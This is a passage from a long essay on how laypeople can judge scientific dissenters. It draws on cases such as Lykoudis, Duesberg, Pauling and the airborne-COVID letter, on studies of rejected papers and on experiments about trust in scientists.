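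Atwood compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who promoted an unorthodox treatment. Like Lykoudis, Gonzalez relied on testimonials, said that his treatment was not toxic, claimed to treat some people free, found political allies, and pleaded for years for a proper trial. So even asking for a trial does not distinguish a dissenter who is right from one who is wrong. Believing the wrong one can cause severe harm. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity, and removed patients' teeth, tonsils and colons.

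Lykoudis answered much of this by asking for a test of Elgaco. He told the minister that the officials' refusal to approve it was understandable, "but their refusal to test it is not!" Atwood thinks that Greek medicine treated him unfairly, though he warns that the only detailed account comes from sympathetic biographers. Gorski finds the request "not unreasonable", but doubts that Lykoudis had enough evidence to justify a trial by modern standards. He admits it would be wrong to apply those standards to the 1960s. A good result would still have helped patients, but Gorski points out that it would not have proved that ulcers were an infection, since antibiotics can act on the gut in other ways.

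A trial with 100 patients could have settled whether Elgaco worked, if its effect was large. If 15 of 50 patients had recovered on ordinary treatment and 30 of 50 on Elgaco, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 trials. Gorski describes how doctors could have run such a trial with the methods of the time, using X-rays before and after treatment, pain scores, and a count of the patients who still needed surgery. The officials were right not to license Elgaco on the evidence they had, but their refusal to test it is harder to defend. It would be easier to defend if they were receiving many similar requests, but there is no mention in the surviving accounts of whether they were.

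Lykoudis could also have done more to test his treatment himself. He saw thousands of patients, and X-rays were available. He didn't have a ready-made comparison like the one Semmelweis found in Vienna's two clinics, but he could have created one by giving Elgaco to every second patient and recording who recovered. He may have thought it wrong to withhold a cure he believed in. Marshall was equally sure he was right, but half the patients in his trial got a placebo instead of the antibiotic.

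## Counting the dissenters who were right and those who were wrong

Semmelweis, Wegener, Lykoudis and Marshall have been studied mainly because they were right. Their cases prove that lay tests can fail a dissenter who is right, but not how often this happens. A layperson judging a new dissenter would want to know a test's false-negative rate (the share of correct dissenters who fail it) and the base rate (the share of all dissenters who are correct). Nobody has measured either, though several people have counted things that come close.

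### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Any collection of famous dissenters suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that passed some filter, in this case being right. Lykoudis had no biographers until Marshall and Warren's discovery gave people a reason to care about him. If acid alone had caused ulcers, he would be as forgotten as a doctor who sold a useless ulcer pill in 1960.

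The famous cases are also a poor sample of the dissenters who were right. Disagreements settled within a few years rarely become well-known stories, so collections of cases favour long, bitter disputes, which probably involve more dissenters with low standing or abrasive manners. This makes false negatives, meaning dissenters who were right but fail the tests, look more common than they are. A smaller error has the opposite effect, because some dissenters who were right must have given up without anyone noticing.

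There are also few good stories. In 2010 the economist Richard Thaler asked contributors to an online magazine for long-held scientific beliefs that were wrong. Edge (2010) reprinted a comment by the journalist Andrew Revkin, who noticed that quite a few contributors had named stomach ulcers. Someone who reads the ulcer story in a dozen places may feel that there have been a dozen such cases. Quartz, which published a list of 20 vindicated ideas, at least told its readers that rejected ideas turn out to be wrong far more often than right.

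The people involved may also have reasons to dwell on the resistance they met. Nautilus reports that Stanley Prusiner, who won the Nobel Prize for showing that a protein causes scrapie and mad cow disease, said in his Nobel speech, "Only a small number of people can grasp the meaning of such discoveries initially." He did have real opponents, one of whom complained about the award on the day it was announced, but as the winner he was not a neutral witness to their doubts.

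### Ten names from a popular list

William Beaty, an electrical engineer in Seattle, compiled a list of scientists who turned out to be right despite their colleagues' ridicule. When the list spread widely online in 2017, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked its first ten entries in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. The list is roughly alphabetical, so he had not picked out the weak entries.

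| Scientist | Idea | What Alexander found | Fits the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius | Salts in solution split into charged atoms | His examiners were doubtful, but leading chemists competed to work with him | No |
| Hannes Alfvén | Electrically charged gas shapes much of space | Astronomers ignored him for about thirty years | Yes |
| John Baird | Television | No trace of the ridicule | No |
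| Robert Bakker | Warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the idea from his professor | No |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain | The transistor | The list itself says nobody ridiculed them | No |
| J Harlen Bretz | A giant flood carved eastern Washington State | Geologists scorned him for decades | Yes |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar | Heavy stars cannot end as white dwarfs | Arthur Eddington attacked him, but others agreed with him and he had a distinguished career | Half |
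| Ernst Chladni | Meteorites come from space | Most scientists came round within ten years | Half |
| Francis Crick and James Watson | The structure of DNA | Their superiors told them to stop because of academic politics | No |
| Christian Doppler | Motion shifts the colour of light | No sign of opposition, and he died a celebrated physicist | No |

That makes three cases out of ten. Alexander concluded that most of the others had faced doubt only briefly, had kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or had belonged to a sizeable minority. He guessed that recognition took ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. By that estimate, Marshall's ten years would be typical and Wegener's fifty exceptional.

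Alexander relied partly on short online biographies, which tend to leave out quarrels. Doppler did have a serious opponent, the mathematician Josef Petzval, who attacked his principle before the Vienna academy in 1852. Readers disputed other entries. One objected that the list credited Chandrasekhar with a theory of black holes, when he had calculated the maximum mass of a white dwarf, and would have given the entry no points. The correction is fair, but it doesn't justify a zero, because the calculation was correct and Eddington was wrong to attack it. Another reader thought astronomers had shunned Alfvén for his theory of the universe, which later measurements contradict, and not for the work that proved right.

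The audit shows that popular accounts exaggerate persecution. It is weaker evidence about lay tests, because most of these people had good positions in the right field and would have passed a test of professional standing even while others doubted them.

Beaty had seen the larger problem long before, in a 2001 post to a physics mailing list, where he wished that the list of famous failures were longer and named two. Polywater was a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. N-rays were a nonexistent form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot thought he had discovered in 1903. Beaty defended mavericks by arguing that a science which shut them out would avoid such mistakes but lose "the few Galileos" along with "the masses of Blondlots". He is surely right about the trade-off, but whether it favours mavericks depends on how many Galileos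 and Blondlots there are.

### Nobel-winning work that journals turned down

Very few people dispute that Nobel laureates were right, so they make a cleaner sample. Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, searched the lectures, autobiographies and interviews of laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine for accounts of resistance to their prize-winning work. He found 19 who described scepticism from other scientists and 24 who described trouble with editors or referees.

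Some of these episodes look like plain misjudgement. *Nature* and *Science* both turned down an early report by Kary Mullis of the polymerase chain reaction, which became the most widely used method of analysing DNA. *Physical Review Letters* rejected John Polanyi's proposal for a new class of lasers as lacking scientific interest, and another journal then printed the identical text. In 1980 the US National Institutes of Health refused to fund Mario Capecchi's attempt to replace chosen genes in mammalian cells, because its reviewers thought success extremely unlikely. When he applied again four years later with evidence that it worked, their reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

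Other cases hardly count as resistance. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's 1937 letter on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells get energy from food, because it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. It offered to keep the letter until there was room, but Krebs sent his paper to another journal, which published it within two months. A biochemical journal apparently found Arne Tiselius's paper too focused on physics. The referee who rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect had found real mistakes in it.

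Campanario warns that he did not sample systematically and that his results do not generalise to all laureates. His counts are a minimum because they leave out laureates who never mentioned a rejection. Well over 500 people had won a science Nobel by then, so the 43 are about 8% of them even if his two groups do not overlap.

Almost all of these scientists would have passed a layperson's tests. Krebs had already published more than fifty papers when *Nature* turned him away. An outsider would have seen a qualified researcher who submitted his work to specialists and published it in a slightly less famous journal. Campanario measured how often insiders fail to recognise good work by other insiders. By contrast, most of the public evidence about Semmelweis's conduct in 1849 and Lykoudis's in 1967 counted against them.

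### What happens to rejected papers

A count of every manuscript a journal receives depends less on which cases people remember. In a 2015 study, the sociologist Kyle Siler and his colleagues Lee and Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted ten years earlier to three medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, other journals published 757, and the remaining 189 either changed radically or disappeared. On the whole the referees did well, since the papers they rated higher generally gained more citations. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and editors had turned away 12 of the top 15 without sending them to referees.

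The figures give little support to the suspicion, raised by Siler, that editors were afraid of unconventional research. The three journals had rejected 92% of the 819 papers that were eventually published somewhere, so random selection at that rate would have rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers about one time in three. Editors had also turned away 77% of all the manuscripts at least once without review, close to the 80% for the 15 most-cited papers. They were no better or worse than chance at spotting the very best papers. Fiona Godlee, who edited the *British Medical Journal*, added that an excellent paper may fall outside a journal's subject.

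Paine and Fox (2018) collected a much larger sample from ecology for *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*. They wrote to more than 52,000 authors and assembled the submission histories of 10,580 published papers. Of these papers, 65% appeared in the first journal they were submitted to. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to gain more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them.

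This comparison makes the journals look better than it should, because articles in famous journals attract citations partly by being there. It is fairer to compare a rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar rank received 16% fewer citations than the median paper there that had been accepted on first submission. Yet 9.2% of all rejected papers were among the most-cited tenth in their new journal, close to the 10% expected if rejection were unrelated to later citations. Rejection was a mild sign of a weaker paper, and a poor guide to which papers would be cited most. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports a similar result for one journal of social simulation, whose own articles averaged 34 citations, against 14 for the rejected papers that other journals published.

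None of this covers papers that nobody published. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows 24,900 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading AI conference, and finds that 71.2% of them never reappeared in any of the places searched. The 7,167 that did reappear were statistically indistinguishable from accepted papers on the study's own measure of scientific influence, and a slightly larger share of them ranked in the top tenth (10.3% against 9.5%). *ReviewGuard* (2026) examines another sample of 2,365 papers that were rejected and later published, and finds that about one in eight gained at least 120 citations. Nobody knows whether the papers that did not reappear were mostly bad or whether their authors had lost heart.

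### Chance, prestige and novelty

Many papers are rejected by chance. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, another AI conference, which sent some of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and 2021. Roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had run the process again. *Position* (2025) lists some of the good papers rejected this way. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one, although Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent people in the field, was an author. ICLR at first rejected Adam, which became a standard method of training neural networks, and then reversed the decision. Both rejections were mistakes, but neither happened because the field refused to accept an unwelcome truth.

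Reputation can also affect what gets published. *Publishing Without Journals* recounts how the psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve published articles in 1982, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented obscure ones, and sent them back to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine articles went through review again and eight were rejected, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". This could be prejudice against obscure institutions or just the usual randomness of peer review, since Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles with the original affiliations for comparison. A controlled experiment in 2017 provides better evidence. Reviewers at a computing conference who could see the authors' names favoured famous people and institutions more than reviewers of the same papers who could not. A dissenter's thin publication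 record may therefore partly reflect obscurity.

It is less clear whether reviewers dislike new ideas as such. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews studies in which novel or risky grant proposals received lower scores, and suggests that applicants of modest standing were penalised most. But *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites evidence that, across 49 journals, more novel submissions were more likely to be accepted, and editors favoured novelty even after taking the referees' advice into account. Both findings can be true, because a grant panel is judging work that hasn't been done and has more reason to fear failure than an editor who already has the results. Neither finding is directly about dissenters, since research can be novel without contradicting anybody.

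Harsh criticism is a poor warning sign. According to *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026), published papers that later became influential had often faced sharper challenges from referees and needed heavier revision. The data include no rejected papers, so they cannot show whether harsh referees also kept good work out.

### How often a whole field is wrong

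Alexander had earlier tried a cruder count, of theories instead of papers, in Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?*. He included only errors about fundamental theories that dated from after 1900 and that everyone now agrees were errors. The correct view also had to be well known at the time and have many supporters, mostly outside the scientific establishment, whom scientists refused to hear. He could think of three cases: the Soviet Union's rejection of genetics under Trofim Lysenko, Freudian psychoanalysis, and behaviourism, the school of psychology that dismissed thoughts and feelings.

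He then guessed that about fifty fields were of similar importance, each with room for five major theories in a century, which gives 250 theories and a failure rate of 1.2%. Adding three errors that he suspected but did not name raised the rate to 2.4%, and allowing for three more that he might have missed raised it to 3.6%.

The figure of 250 deserves little weight. One reader pointed out that two of the three failures came from subjects Alexander knew well and that the third was notorious. He may have missed failures in fields he knew less well, such as soil science. His conditions also leave out Wegener and Marshall, who argued their cases mainly among scientists.

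Even a perfect version of this count would give the share of theories that were wrong, but a layperson needs the share of dissenters who were right. A correct theory can have many critics, all of them wrong, and a false one may have several wrong critics for each right one. Unless dissenters are good at choosing which theories to dispute, the share of them who are right is probably lower than the share of theories that are wrong.

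### The missing failures

To find that share, someone would have to count the dissenters who were wrong, and few people have tried. In the nineteenth century the British mathematician Augustus De Morgan collected hundreds of "paradoxers", his word for people whose views stood "apart from the general opinion". Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy* notes that he included some mainstream figures. His collection is not a full count, since it includes only people who came to his attention.

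Mathematics has better records. In 1908 the scientific society in Göttingen announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The society received 621 attempts in the first year and thousands more after that. All were wrong until Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, found a proof in the 1990s. He collected the money in 1997.

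The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a similar list for the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. He recorded 116 claimed solutions between 1986 and 2016. The conclusion was that P equals NP in 61 of them, that P does not equal NP in 49, and something else in the other six, such as that nobody can settle the question. None succeeded, and the problem is still open.

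These odds are terrible, but they may not apply to medicine or geology. Most of the Fermat entrants were not dissenters, since they offered bad proofs of a true theorem that mathematicians generally believed. Of Woeginger's 116, only the 61 who claimed that P equals NP disagreed with most experts. Famous puzzles that anyone can understand also attract amateurs, especially when there is a cash prize. The prize for proving Fermat's theorem was 100,000 marks, and there was no comparable prize for explaining how mountains form.

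A single gap also ruins a proof, whereas a scientific theory can be wrong in many details and still be right about the main thing. Wegener was wrong about what force moves the continents and how fast they move, but he was right that they move. Scientific questions may also have fewer possible answers. Doctors looking for the cause of ulcers had a handful of candidates, including infection, so a doctor who picked infection with little evidence still had some chance of being right. Dissenting doctors are probably right much more often than people who send in proofs of Fermat's theorem, but no one knows how much more often.

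Outside mathematics, failed claims are usually forgotten unless the person who made them was famous for something else. The physicist Michael Nielsen's page *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* collects beliefs held since 1900 that most of the believer's contemporaries thought completely misguided and that never caught on. It is the opposite of Beaty's list and just as selective.

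### Eminent dissenters who were wrong

Such people matter because they passed the standing test but were wrong. The blogger Enfascination's list *Never too smart to be very wrong* includes the great statistician Ronald Fisher, who denied that smoking causes lung cancer, and the biologist Peter Duesberg.

Duesberg studied cancer-causing viruses at the University of California, Berkeley, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986. The following year he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV does not cause AIDS, and he later blamed drug use instead. HIV belongs to the family of viruses he had spent his career studying. He published in leading journals and debated his opponents in *Science* in 1988. A layperson who checked that year would have found little wrong with his credentials or conduct.

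The evidence contradicted Duesberg. British researchers compared men with severe haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Between 1985 and 1992, about 8 in 1,000 of the uninfected men died each year, the same as before the epidemic. Among infected men, the rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by 1991–92. Duesberg did not change his mind, and in 2000 the South African president Thabo Mbeki put him on an advisory panel on AIDS. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the government's delay in providing HIV drugs had led to more than 330,000 deaths.

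Linus Pauling had won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace when he published a popular book in 1970 claiming that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds. On Anderson's ranking he was about halfway up, as a scientist from another field with relevant skills, but a layperson impressed by the prizes would have placed him much higher. He had also gone to the public before making his case to medical specialists. Later trials found that regular vitamin C does not reduce how many colds most people catch, though it shortens adults' colds by about 8%.

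In 1976 Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 patients with terminal cancer who took vitamin C had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients who had not. They had not assigned the patients at random. When the Mayo Clinic ran a randomised trial, it found no benefit. Pauling objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have weakened their immune systems. The clinic's second trial, published in 1985, used patients who had not had chemotherapy and again found no benefit. Pauling then objected that the patients had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. Like the reptile argument in Anderson's whale example, these objections have the form of a reply, and an outsider would have had trouble telling when they had become excuses.

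More recent cases are easier. In *You're probably not Galileo*, Browne and Kavanagh discuss the biologists Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein, who called the COVID-19 vaccines dangerous and promoted the antiparasitic drug ivermectin as a highly effective cure. Heying had compared their position to Galileo's and Pasteur's, while conceding that for every Pasteur there must be thousands of people whose ideas failed. Browne and Kavanagh call this the Galileo gambit, the mistake of treating opposition from experts as a reason to believe something. They note that any large field contains some genuine experts who disagree with the majority, so finding one proves little. They recommend looking at relevant expertise and track record, and Heying and Weinstein do badly on both, though Duesberg would have done well in 1988.

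### The letter on airborne COVID-19

Some dissenters behave impeccably and are right. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne and that it spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or so. In early April, 36 specialists in air quality and aerosols, the tiny particles that float in air, asked the WHO to reconsider. Its experts met them but were not persuaded. In July the aerosol scientist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal in *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, supported by 239 scientists. They argued that people could catch the virus from particles lingering in indoor air, and asked for better ventilation.

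The WHO's advisers had a reason to doubt airborne spread, since COVID-19 spread less readily than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease. But the organisation acknowledged within days that evidence was emerging, revised its public guidance in the spring of 2021 to include inhaled particles, and was using the word "airborne" by the end of that year. Wegener and Marshall waited longer for acceptance, but the change was slow for people deciding in 2020 whether to open windows or disinfect surfaces.

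| Check | Duesberg, 1988 | Pauling on cancer, 1979 | Morawska and Milton, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Pass | Unclear: a great chemist, but not a medical researcher | Pass |
| Honesty | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Responsibility | Pass | Unclear: a popular book first, then journals and replies to critics | Pass |
| Consensus | Fail | Fail | Unclear: health agencies disagreed, but many aerosol specialists supported them |
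| Right? | No | No | Yes |

A layperson who looked only at credentials and conduct could not have told Duesberg from Morawska. The visible difference was that hundreds of qualified people had publicly endorsed her claim, while very few specialists supported his.

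## How lay people judge dissenting scientists in experiments

A layperson could distinguish Morawska from Duesberg by how many qualified supporters each had, but only by thinking to check. Psychologists have run experiments to test what ordinary readers notice about a scientist and how much it affects their trust. Many use a questionnaire that Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme published in 2015, in which readers rate a scientist's expertise, integrity and benevolence (concern for other people). The expertise and integrity ratings roughly match Anderson's checks of standing and honesty. No rating directly covers whether the scientist submits to review or answers critics.

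### Qualifications and vested interests

Of these experiments, three by van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, come closest to a dissenter's situation. Each participant read 16 short news items. In each item, a scientist reported a real finding from *Nature* or *Science*, for example that northern black swifts fly higher on moonlit nights, and another expert with the same title called such findings debatable. The researchers varied whether this dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether the dissenter had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills or a commitment to a rival theory.

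In the third experiment, 105 Australians rated the dissenter's trustworthiness at an average of 5.5 out of 10 if the dissenter worked in the relevant field and 3.4 if not, a gap of 0.93 standard deviations, which psychologists call a large effect. A vested interest mattered less, lowering the rating from 5.0 to 4.0, or 0.40 standard deviations. So readers do apply something like Anderson's test of standing, and a meteorologist writing about geology should expect to be trusted less. Even a dissenter from the right field was trusted less than the scientist on the other side, who averaged 6.6 in those items. But this comparison is uneven, because one scientist reported a finding and the other gave no reasons.

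Readers' belief in the finding itself changed much less. In the same experiment, belief averaged 6.4 out of 10 when the dissenter was a specialist and 6.8 when not. Vested interests had no overall effect on belief in two of the three samples, the exception being first-year psychology students. Readers seem to have rated the dissenter lower for a conflict of interest but mostly ignored it when deciding what was true. Some had missed the conflict, since participants noticed conflicts less reliably than they noticed the wrong expertise.

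In all three experiments, the dissenter's field affected trust in the original scientist only among participants who scored well on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning. Anderson thought people with a high-school education could run her checks, but this result suggests that many of them will not do so unprompted. Every version of the experiments included a dissenter, so the results cannot show how much the disagreement itself lowered belief.

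### Anger and enthusiasm

Some of the dissenters who turned out to be right were rude about their opponents. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, showed participants a scientific debate in which one speaker used either neutral language, such as "a series of methodological mistakes", or aggressive language, such as "really dumb" mistakes. Participants found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and the speaker's information less credible. Semmelweis used much harsher language in his open letters, where he wrote of murder.

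Ordinary readers are judging scientists here by their rudeness, which is not among Anderson's criteria. Rudeness is probably a poor test of a claim, since an insult does not change the evidence behind it. It can also lower trust in the person insulted. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), an experiment with 222 trainee teachers, an uncivil debate lowered the perceived expertise, integrity and benevolence of both experts. A calm majority may therefore not benefit when a dissenter loses his temper, if the whole exchange turns into a quarrel.

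Enthusiasm can reduce trust too. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, a 2020 study also by König and Jucks, had participants read health advice in an online forum. Readers thought an author who used glowing language was more manipulative and less sincere than one who wrote neutrally, and believed the advice less. This would have counted against Lykoudis, who presented his pill as nearly perfect, and perhaps against Marshall, whom one sceptic thought a zealot. Whether the author was a scientist or a lobbyist made no significant difference, although the lobbyist scored slightly lower on every measure. The researchers suspected that readers had missed the author's job because only one sentence mentioned it.

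Nowak and Krämer, in *When the public disagrees* (2025), tested neutral, critical and angry comments beneath a scientist's social media post. Angry comments reduced the scientist's perceived trustworthiness mainly when the post relied on anecdotes instead of research. Such comments would therefore do the most harm to a dissenter who had testimonials but no trial, and in this case readers' instincts are consistent with good scientific practice.

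### Admitting limits and mistakes

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments on a scientist's manner. It covers five studies with 2,034 participants in total. In three of them, participants read an article that portrayed an invented scientist as either humble or overconfident about what she or he knew. In the first of these, a colleague said either that "Dr Moore is not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" or that she was not afraid to assert what she knew. Two of the three studies also had a neutral version. The table gives average ratings, with trust on a seven-point scale.

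| Invented scientist's subject | Participants | Trust: overconfident / neutral / humble | Belief in the research: overconfident / neutral / humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for long COVID | 317 | 5.6 / 6.2 / 6.4 | 4.5 / 5.0 / 4.9 |
| Talking across political divides | 369 | 5.3 / 6.0 / 6.5 | 4.2 / 4.4 / 4.5 |
| Plant-rich diets and the climate | 371 | 5.3 / not tested / 6.3 | 4.2 / not tested / 4.6 |

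The descriptions accounted for 14% to 23% of the variation in trust but only 2% to 4% of the variation in belief. An overconfident dissenter would therefore lose a good deal of people's trust but somewhat less of their belief in the argument. Semmelweis announced that he had found the only eternally true cause, and Wegener called a bad measurement a brilliant confirmation, so readers had reason to think both men overconfident.

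The same cue can mislead readers. A few sentences of praise made an invented scientist seem much more trustworthy, which supports Harris's worry that people without expertise can benefit from appearing humble.

The fifth study used statements closer to what scientists actually say. A sample of 679 people, matched to the US census, read an interview with a scientist about taking a break from social media. The scientist sounded personally humble in one version, explained the limits of the methods in a second, explained the limits of the results in a third, and did none of these in a fourth. Trust did not differ reliably between the versions, perhaps because it was above six out of seven in all of them. But belief in the research averaged 5.4 in the fourth version, 5.0 when the scientist explained the limits of the methods, and 4.9 when the scientist explained the limits of the results.

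Koetke and colleagues describe this as the approach backfiring, which is true if the aim is to persuade. But if the aim is accuracy, readers should believe a study less when they learn what is wrong with it. A reader who became less confident after seeing Marshall and Warren's caveat about cause and effect would have been reasoning well. The problem arises when a careful dissenter admits the limits of the evidence and a careless opponent does not, because the reader then loses confidence only in the dissenter.

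Admitting an outright mistake seems to go better. Fetterman and his team ran five experiments on how people see scientists who publicly say they were wrong. In one, 500 participants read an invented article about a scientist whose earlier research had failed. According to the University of Houston's *Common* (2026), such an admission can improve how people see the scientist. In another experiment, a researcher criticised and dismissed someone's failed attempt to repeat his work, and participants then thought him less competent and less ethical, and his original result less likely to be correct. If he looked into the difference instead, they thought well of him. These judgements are the nearest that participants in these experiments come to applying Anderson's test of responsibility, and they would have helped Wegener, who printed other people's corrections to his own figures.

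### Going against the crowd

A dissenter's main disadvantage is that other experts disagree. *A cognitive perspective on trust in science* (Pfänder, 2025) reports experiments in which participants saw several people answer a question that the participants knew nothing about. When the answers were close together, participants inferred that they were accurate and that the people who gave them were competent. Hints that those people might be biased weakened the inference. Pfänder's simulations suggest that this reasoning is sound as long as the people answering are independent and unbiased. Goldman put much the same condition on counting experts.

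The questions were not about science, and the participants judged a group rather than a lone dissenter. Still, if agreement makes people look competent, a lone dissenter presumably looks less competent as well as less likely to be right. Pfänder also argues that people come to trust scientists because they are impressed by the discovery of something so hard to know, such as the size of the Milky Way. But people are impressed only if they already believe the discovery. Wegener's claim that continents had moved thousands of kilometres was as hard to know as anything in geology, but it could not impress someone who thought it false.

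Hicks and Lobato repeated an earlier experiment on whether scientists lose trust by disclosing their values. They found no such loss, but they did find signs that trust depended on whether the scientist concluded that a chemical was harmful. A scientist who warns of danger may therefore be trusted differently from one who offers reassurance, even if their credentials and manner are the same.

### The Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana

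Experiments give readers tidy facts about a scientist, but in Ghana in 2015 people had to judge rival experts from newspapers and the radio while Ebola was spreading in nearby countries. Researchers planned to test two Ebola vaccines in Ghana, mainly in the town of Hohoe, although the country had no cases. In *Controversial Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana*, Kummervold, Schulz and colleagues (2017) followed the dispute over the trials through 139 online news articles.

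On 21 May a radio station's website reported a "clandestine" plan to experiment on midwifery students. The researchers were not allowed to publicise the trials while Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority was still reviewing them, so they looked secretive. Nine days later a campaign group announced that an Ebola outbreak was "100% sure to happen" if the trials went ahead. A third of the articles repeated some version of this fear, but the vaccines used a cold virus and extracts that could not cause Ebola. On 10 June newspapers reported that the regulator had approved the trials and that the health minister, on Parliament's orders, had decided to suspend them.

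The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, called the trials unsafe and asked ten technical questions. The university running the research answered them point by point on 26 June, and its lead scientist, Fred Binka, offered to take the vaccine himself. Newspapers kept reprinting the questions without the answers until at least 5 July, and only one article reported the reply, on 8 July.

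Anderson's checks give confusing results here. On standing, the regulator had the legal duty to assess trials, but the Academy had the more famous members, and because both spoke as institutions, a reader could not rank the individuals. Anderson also advises laypeople to consult national academies, and here the Academy opposed the trials. On honesty, foreign drug companies stood to gain. On responsibility, the researchers had behaved properly by replying to each objection, but they would have failed the check because the press left out their replies, and a newspaper reader would have thought that they had ignored all ten objections.

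*Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* uses this case to argue that laypeople cannot easily carry out Anderson's checks, and that scientists and journalists should provide the information the checks require. Providing it would have helped in Ghana, where many rural people rely on the radio and have less schooling than Anderson assumes. It would help less against experts who lie about themselves.

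Some local people did have good evidence. Togbe Gabusu, the area's paramount chief, said that the researchers had met and satisfied the traditional leaders before the row began, and that their research centre had worked in the town for years. This was a track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence. Aggrey and Shrum (2020) interviewed people in Hohoe for *Politics and trust in Ebola vaccine trials* and concluded that fear of Ebola and national politics shaped how trust broke down. Parliament approved both trials five months after the suspension, but as of 2017 neither had gone ahead.

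The Ghanaian researchers were not dissenters, and whether Ghana should have hosted the trials was partly a question of values. But a dissenter who replies to every critic where the public never looks is in the same position as those researchers.

### Trusting the wrong expert

People who reject the scientific consensus often think they are deferring to experts. In *Misplaced trust in expertise*, the philosophers Michel Croce and Neri Marsili describe three kinds of source that mislead them. Fake experts lack the competence they claim, like Del Bigtree, a television producer who campaigns against vaccines. Epistemic trespassers have real expertise but give advice on another subject. Rogue experts know the subject but make confident claims that the evidence does not support, like Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2008 and later made wild claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

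Croce and Marsili think rogue experts are the most dangerous because they have the degrees and achievements that laypeople are told to look for. In the Adelaide experiments, rogue experts would have received the higher ratings for expertise. The two philosophers conclude that people who trust such experts are often less to blame than critics suppose, though there are sometimes warning signs, such as a record of misconduct. A follower can explain away even those signs by saying that the establishment is punishing someone who spoke out. Admirers of a dissenter who is right would say the same thing, and they would sometimes be correct.

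The authors do not count every dissenter as a rogue. They exclude Einstein and Copernicus, so long as the two did not misrepresent the evidence that other scientists had. The authors' test is whether a speaker's confidence matches the evidence. Giovanni Schiaparelli, who reported straight lines on Mars in 1877, was wrong but reasonable by the standards of his time. Percival Lowell was unreasonable to declare that intelligent aliens had made the lines to irrigate their crops.

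By this definition an expert can be both rogue and right, since someone who claims far more certainty than the evidence allows may still be correct. Semmelweis comes close to this in 1862, when his evidence for hand-washing was far stronger than his evidence for a single cause of childbed fever. Wegener would count as a trespasser in geology, but the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who introduced the idea of trespassing, allows that some questions need evidence from several fields. Continental drift was surely one of those questions.

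The distinction between honest dissenters and rogue experts is a good one, but it is of limited use to laypeople, who would have to know the evidence to see that a scientist's confidence exceeds it. They can observe the scientist's tone, and the humility experiments show how easily tone changes trust.

### What nobody has tested

Nearly all these studies measure trust, and a reader who trusts a scientist more is not necessarily more accurate. Pfänder does report a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) of how accurately people judge news. People around the world could generally tell true stories from false ones, though they were slightly more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. This result may not apply to scientific disputes that experts have yet to settle.

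None of these studies showed participants a dissenter who was right. In the Adelaide experiments, the dissenters disputed published findings without giving reasons, so they made no argument that later evidence could vindicate. The humility studies used invented scientists, and readers had no correct answer to find. Most participants also read only a few paragraphs, once, about subjects they had little reason to care about.

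A better experiment would use real disputes that are now settled. Researchers would choose them from a complete list, such as every challenge to accepted views in certain journals over certain years, so that the sample included forgotten failures as well as famous successes. For each dispute, someone who did not know the outcome would write a file without names, containing only what an outsider could have known at the time. Participants would estimate the probability that the dissenter was right, and the researchers would discard answers from anyone who recognised the case. Some participants would see only the scientific argument, while others would also see the dissenter's standing, conduct or support among experts. The researchers could then check which information made the estimates more accurate.

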